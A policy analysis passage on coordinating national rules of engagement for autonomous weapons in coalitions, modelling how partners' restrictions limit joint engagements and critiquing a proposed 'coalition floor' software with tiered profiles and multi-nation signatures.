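The second column shows how many engagements at least one partner permits. If the rules are independent, all three partners refuse only 1.2 in 100 engagements (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4). The differences that most restrict a mixed kill chain therefore also give a commander the most freedom when each country can act alone. A coalition that assigns each engagement to a partner that permits it can attack more targets than its most permissive member would.

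A country won't always have a sensor, a fighter and a wingman of its own in the right place. If A had all three within reach of only half the targets, and its rule refused the same share of those as of the full set, it could carry out 45 engagements alone. That is more than the mixed formation could carry out if the rules are independent, but not if they are nested. A country with few aircraft will have to mix its kill chains more often, so its partners' rules will restrict it more.

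Real rules are probably somewhere between nested and independent. All governments worry about civilians, so they will tend to refuse many of the same attacks. The model counts every engagement equally, though one launcher may matter more than ten lorries. It also assumes that a government's rule covers the help it gives as well as its own attacks. If A will pass any target to a partner, A drops out of the calculation and the figure for the independent case rises to 42 in 100.

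### The coalition floor

Planners now handle such overlaps with spreadsheets and officers who can refuse a target. Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* proposes using software instead. The idea is untested. The article reports no trial or simulation, and the two coalition examples in which it calls the idea "demonstrated" are scenarios on paper.

Each government would write its rules in a machine-readable profile divided into tiers. One tier might allow only the interception of incoming weapons. A higher tier might allow attacks under human supervision, and an even higher one might allow attacks that the system starts by itself within agreed rules of engagement. Software would compare the profiles and find the most conservative tier that every participant can endorse. The article calls this tier the "coalition floor", although it is the upper limit on what the coalition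 could authorise. The software would recalculate it whenever a country joined or left, a government changed its profile, or the mission changed.

An attack would also need digital signatures from secure hardware that each nation controls. One signature might be enough to shoot down an incoming missile. A majority might have to sign for an attack on a type of target that the coalition had vetted beforehand, and every nation might have to sign for anything else. The partners would negotiate these numbers before the operation. Each partner would also keep a secret log and publish a digital fingerprint of the relevant entries. The others could check later that nobody had altered those entries, which would help them trust the log without reading it.

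If a wingman loses its link to a partner whose confirmation it needs, it falls back on the most conservative limit in its standing authorisation. Even after the link returns, the partners have to give a fresh authorisation before the wingman regains its earlier freedom.

Under this proposal, a system that several countries had built together would carry the strictest of their rules in its profile. Every partner would then have to follow the strictest rule, at least in missions that all of them fly together. It is less clear what would happen if Britain flew the GCAP fighter without Italy. If the Italian rule still applied, Britain would lose much of its freedom of action.

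A profile needs definite answers, which governments have mostly avoided giving. Germany's position on attacks after a lost link is ambiguous, so two officials might put Germany in different tiers. The article places Japan among the more restrictive countries, yet Japan's reply to the United Nations was looser on this point than Germany's or Italy's. If a profile is ambiguous, the software would fall back on the most conservative limit that the partners can jointly support, so a government that had stayed vague to keep its options open would lose those options.

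Tiers are also designed for nested rules, which differ only in how much autonomy they allow. But many national rules depend on the place, the type of target or the age of the information. The proposal would let partners set separate limits for different tasks, which helps a little, but the profiles would need many more conditions to describe real rules. The software would then have to calculate where they all overlap, which might leave the coalition with 37.8 per cent rather than 60.

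Oktenli also wants allies to publish profiles of this kind and adopt a shared, tested way to halt any coalition system, whichever country owns it. The common halt procedure seems useful even if the rest of the idea fails. Publishing the profiles is riskier, because an enemy could learn the rules without having to probe for them. Allies could exchange the profiles in secret, though an enemy might still learn the rules by watching the systems operate.

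If a person has to approve each signature, the system will be too slow for a target that is visible for only a few seconds. If the hardware signs automatically, the signature shows only that the attack fits a profile written earlier. Automatic signing may still prevent forged orders, but it adds no human judgement.

The number of signatures required also affects whether a divided coalition can make conflicting decisions. In the article's example of an American, Japanese, Indian and Australian patrol, any two countries can authorise an attack on a vetted type of target. If jamming splits the patrol into two pairs, each pair still has two signatures and could make a different decision. The article's solution is to shrink the coalition's authority until the partners have authorised a smaller group. Requiring three signatures would be simpler, because two separated groups could never both have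 three.

Shrinking authority when links fail is the cautious choice, but it lets an enemy with a good jammer impose the strictest rules on the whole coalition. An intermittent link causes what the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, calls "permission flapping", in which a weapon keeps switching between higher and lower levels of freedom. The institute recommends withdrawing permission as soon as a required condition fails and using a separate rule to restore it, much as a thermostat switches heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. The proposal's requirement for fresh authorisation would stop the flapping, but in heavy jamming the wingmen might rarely get their permission back.

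Nobody seems to have a tested way to coordinate several countries' rules of engagement without slowing their forces down. The US Air Force's Air University is still asking for one in its research topic *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*.

A computed limit would show a commander exactly how much each ally reduces the share of engagements the formation could carry out. In the invented example, the formation could carry out 37.8 engagements in 100 with all three partners and independent rules. Without C, it could carry out 63, provided that A or B had a wingman to take over C's part. Commanders already know that some allies are more restricted than others, but seeing the exact difference would make it more tempting to leave the more restricted ones at home.

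C could avoid this by bringing something the others needed, such as an airbase or a large number of aircraft. Otherwise it would have a strong reason to change its profile, so a system designed to protect the strictest partner's rule could add to the pressure on that partner to relax it. If C permitted 90 per cent instead of 60, the full formation's total would rise to 56.7, and the commander would gain less by leaving C out.
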